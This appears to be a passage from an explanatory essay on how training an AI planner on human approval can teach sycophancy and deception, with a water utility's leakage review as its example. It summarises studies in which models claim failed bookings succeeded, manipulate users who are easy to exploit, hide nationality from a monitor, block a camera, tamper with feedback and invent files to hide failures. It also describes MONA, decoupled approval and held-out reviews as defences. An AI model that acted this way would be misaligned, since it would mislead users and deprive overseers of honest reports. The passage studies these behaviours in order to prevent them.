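A review also leaves a record of what the proposer wrote and what the reviewer asked and approved. A developer can train the next version of the proposer on these records. Training on the head of operations' objections would teach it to protect the dialysis clinic, which is a good reason to use them. But the records also include that reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer once approved step 9 under the heading "improving data quality", training will reward the proposer for that heading.

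### How a verdict becomes a habit

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict the ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher ratings from the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to a habit that a model already has. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer grows in proportion to

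e^(βr)

where r is the answer's predicted rating and β measures how hard the training pushes. A habit becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the answers that don't.

Suppose the planner describes step 9 vaguely in 10% of its drafts, and vague drafts get a rating one point higher than plain ones. If β is 2, training multiplies the odds of a vague description by e², or about 7.4, and the share of vague drafts rises from 10% to 45%. If β is 4, it rises to 86%. This requires no intent to mislead, because training makes whichever kind of draft gets higher ratings more common. Training also changes every later plan, whereas choosing the best-rated of several finished plans affects only that choice.

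Shapira and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting more strongly for highly rated replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore help or harm, depending on what the raters reward.

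Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the question's misconception will prefer answers that confirm it. Plan review normally works this way, since the head of operations both writes the brief and judges the plan. The utility could have another engineer supply the ratings for training, though nobody has yet tested whether this helps.

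### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on approval makes mistakes harder to catch. They did not tell the models to deceive. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. They trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' human judges, and another version with a reward model built from general preferences between chatbots. The programming model's reward imitated a hurried human tester, who typically runs only two or three simple tests.

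Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know which outputs came from a model after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
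|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judges' verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. The figures in the last column, the experiment's closest measure of false approval, rose by 18 to 24 points. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort does not explain the rise.

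The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, picked supportive fragments from the passage, and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried. A leakage plan could change in the same way, with fewer obvious mistakes and more steps that nobody can follow.

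These models were small, and the evaluators worked under strict time limits. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the damage.

### Learning whom to mislead

The model in that experiment had no history with its evaluators. A planner that has worked with the same head of operations for months has much more information about its reviewer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns when the users it talks to rate it. Other language models simulated the users. After each batch of conversations, the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-tuned model, on the users' positive and negative ratings.

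In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it encouraged harmful habits, left out the risks of a harmful choice, and agreed with extreme political views.

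The most troubling result came from a setting where users asked for advice as if from a therapist. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while advising the other 98% properly. Similarly, if fifty utilities used the same planner and one head of operations never opened the appendix, training on the utilities' ratings could teach the planner to put awkward figures in the appendix for that customer alone, and the other 49 would see nothing wrong.

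Two obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on public safety tests but left much of its harmful behaviour. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The trained models also wrote reasoning that justified manipulation as for the user's own good, although the training had not involved any written reasoning. A reviewer who checks a planner's reasoning for bad intent might therefore find only concern for the user.

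All the users were simulated, and some were designed to be easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues showed what training can teach a model if such users exist, but did not measure how common they are.

### Feedback from real users

Developers have since seen milder versions of the problem in products in public use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported OpenAI's explanation that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which weakened its main one. User ratings had thus helped cause the fault, but OpenAI also treated them as evidence that the update was sound. According to *The User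 Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but good ratings from users in a trial persuaded the company to go ahead.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions. In a live trial, the version with the strongest training received 28% more of these reactions than the version without it, and a moderate version received 9.7% more. The stronger the training, the more the model's helpfulness score fell, and its safety score fell too. Under stronger training, the model began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect reactions. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom reward refusals. The utility's approval records have the same bias against a planner that truthfully answers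 "no plan meets these conditions".

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, found that users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question. Training on such ratings teaches a model to write long answers instead of asking what the user needs. The developers judged the ratings unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only as an extra score for ranking drafts, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

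*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports training experiments on a model that initially deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to. Training that rewarded business results did not clearly increase this rate. Only one method, which favoured honesty, clearly changed it, lowering it to 40%. But training often changed how well the lies worked. Fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception made the model's lies succeed more often, even when the grades favoured honesty. Another method that favoured honesty made them succeed 32 percentage points less often. Counting a planner's false statements before and after training could therefore miss a more important change in how often those statements deceive.

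Models can also corrupt the record itself. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents based on eleven language models on tasks that they could not complete as instructed. The agents typically hid the failure by guessing results, swapping in other sources or inventing files, and telling them not to do so helped only a little. Although the study does not show that training on approval caused this behaviour, it means that the utility should not let the planner report its own results into the data used to train its successor.

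### Rewarding each action separately

Suppose a developer uses the transcript of a ten-round review for training and rewards the planner because the head of operations approved the plan at the end. That reward applies to all ten rounds, including any early answer that made the head of operations less watchful later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to avoid this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

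Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here rᵢ is the reward for the current action, the later terms are future rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Myopic, or short-sighted, training keeps only rᵢ.

Suppose the head of operations asks in round one how the utility estimates household use. A plain answer earns a reward of 0.7. A slanted answer, which makes the present estimate sound outdated, earns 0.6 but raises the expected reward for step 9 in round two from 0.2 to 0.8. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it reinforces the slanted answer, which totals 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, over the plain one, which totals 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Myopic training reinforces the plain answer because it counts only the round-one reward, which is 0.7 for the plain answer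 and 0.6 for the slanted one.

A planner that cared only about immediate results would be of little use, because much good work pays off later. The listening devices in step 1 save no water until crews repair the leaks they find. MONA therefore adds a second reward, Aᵢ, for how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The planner learns to maximise

rᵢ + Aᵢ

The overseer gives the approval Aᵢ without seeing what the action leads to. The planner can still learn long plans, but only ones whose early steps make sense to the overseer.

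Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the current state, every later state, and all present and future rewards. A MONA agent has one only over the current state and the two rewards for the current action. The proof uses a diagram of what influences what, and in the MONA version no arrow leads from a later state or reward to the quantity that the agent maximises.

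### Three tests of MONA

The method was tested in three artificial settings. Both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards for later actions counted towards earlier ones.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but it wrote better programs. This held over ten runs of each method. The setting was somewhat unnatural because the team had prompted the model to be a bad programmer at the start to leave room for improvement.

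The second setting resembles plan review more closely. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the monitor did not detect this. The model described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant, for whom approval was the right decision in this data, and doubtfully for an English one. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

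In the third setting, an agent moved boxes on a small grid and earned a reward for pushing one into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box went in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended. It usually did so even when its approval scores were somewhat inaccurate. With very inaccurate scores, it had to look further ahead to complete the task at all.

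### When approval depends on results

Basing approval on what actually happened can bring the problem back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval score with the result of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The summary-writing model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to it. Training was still myopic, but the approval score now depended on the result of the later decision.

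They therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much each depends on results. The most cautious is for the overseer to approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Next, the overseer judges whether the action will help if the agent carries on with the task. They used this method in the main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The methods that depend more on results are, in order, asking a prediction market, finishing the task in a simulator, and waiting for the real result, which amounts to ordinary training.

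This appears to conflict with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding correct answers reduced the harm. But the right answer to a question about a passage is fixed before the model writes anything, whereas the model can influence reported leakage, as steps 7 and 9 show. Rewarding results is safe only to the extent that the model cannot affect how people measure them.

For training, the head of operations should score step 5 on its expected effects before the trial on one street begins. They should still review the trial afterwards to improve their judgement of later steps. Under MONA, later scores informed by the trial add nothing to the reward for step 5.

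### What MONA leaves in place

MONA removes the reward for preparing a reviewer over several rounds, but an agent can still be rewarded for misleading the reviewer within a single round. If the heading "improving data quality" gets step 9 approved as soon as the head of operations reads it, MONA will reinforce that heading, as any other training on approval would. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They also warn that a model may manipulate over several rounds for reasons other than this training, for example because it already has aims of its own.

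The protection therefore depends on what counts as one action. If the planner submits twelve steps and their explanations in one document and receives a single score, step 3 can make the reader more receptive to step 9, and MONA will not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each action no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The utility could score each step and each answer separately for training but still approve or reject the plan as a whole, so that it notices steps that combine badly.

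MONA can also keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Likewise, if an odd pattern of night-time pressures saved a great deal of water for reasons that no engineer understood, the planner would not be rewarded for proposing it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, preferring better monitoring, but those systems were weak and did low-stakes work, whereas controlling a district's water supply has higher stakes.

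The main later test, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), used the grid with the camera. Heath confirmed from the original team's published data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. The MONA network was trained with perfect approval scores. Heath replaced these with predictions from a simple trained model, as a developer with few human ratings would have to. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games.

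This is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the cheating back. Heath concludes that the hard part now is building approval scores that are good enough to learn from and hard to exploit. The utility would have to get those scores from the same fallible reviewers.

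### Rating an action that nobody took

Even with MONA, a proposer gains if its current action distorts the rating of that same action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses one form of this problem. The agent draws two actions independently in the same situation. It carries out one and learns only from the overseer's rating of the other.

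Suppose the planner can send a plain summary, which deserves a rating of 6, or a flattering one, which deserves 4 but puts the head of operations in a generous mood that adds 5 points to any rating they give. If they rate the summary they received, the flattering one scores 9 and the plain one 6. Now suppose the planner sends each summary half the time, and the head of operations instead rates a second summary, drawn independently with the same odds. The generous mood is then equally likely whichever summary they rate, so it adds an average of 2.5 points to both. The plain summary scores 8.5 and the flattering one 6.5, which matches the two-point difference in the ratings they deserve.

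Uesato and colleagues prove that this works in general if the distortion adds the same amount to every rating the overseer might give at that moment. They tested it in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collected apples and its feedback passed through movable blocks. The agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
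|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing ordinary rewards with short-sighted training on approval, as in MONA. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradient, a common training algorithm, it brought the rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task, so the experiment did not test human judgement.

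In a plan review, the assumption about distortion will often fail. A cheerful tone may raise every rating, but a misleading argument for step 9 raises the rating of step 9 specifically. Uesato and colleagues call actions of this kind self-aggrandizing and note that they break the assumption. Decoupling is also less suitable when the actions are texts, because the head of operations has to read a summary to rate it, and a summary the planner did not send may mislead them just as much as one it did. It is better suited to actions that influence the reviewer in other ways, such as changing the settings of the utility's dashboard. Even then, reviewers have to judge actions whose effects they never see, which can be harder than judging actions that were carried out.

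### Reviews that stay out of training

Training an agent against a safeguard can teach it to evade that safeguard, as the second row of the table shows. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise tampering. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had never encountered it. When they used the detector to penalise an agent during training, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria.

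Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to release a system, instead of using it as a training reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle follows a related rule that no answer a person reads counts towards its reward. The utility could similarly set aside a share of its reviews. It should choose them at random before the proposer submits anything, so that nobody can decide afterwards which reviews look good enough to keep. The developer should receive nothing from these reviews, not even the head of operations' questions. The critic's reports, the second reviewer's notes and the results of planted faults should also be withheld from the developer.

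Reserved plans become less useful with repeated use, as do the held-back checks on a revised plan. If the developer tests twenty versions of a planner on the same reserved plans and releases the one with the best result, the developer has selected for whatever problems those tests miss.

The reserved reviews must also test whether the reviewer catches faults. OpenAI's trial with users was separate from the training, but it measured whether they liked the model, so it could not expose a model that had become too eager to please. The developers in Wen and colleagues' experiment would likewise have seen approval rise and concluded that the model was improving. The utility should use reserved plans whose faults its engineers already know, and count how many the head of operations approves. Automatic checks may not be enough. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activity.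 It had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models, whose misleading behaviour nobody had intended.

A single utility will struggle to run this test. It would need to review about 65 flawed plans with each version of the planner to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 41% to 65%, which is as large as the rise in the first row of Wen and colleagues' results. Detecting smaller rises would require many more plans. A supplier with dozens of customers could pool its customers' reserved reviews, as long as the team training the planner has no access to them.
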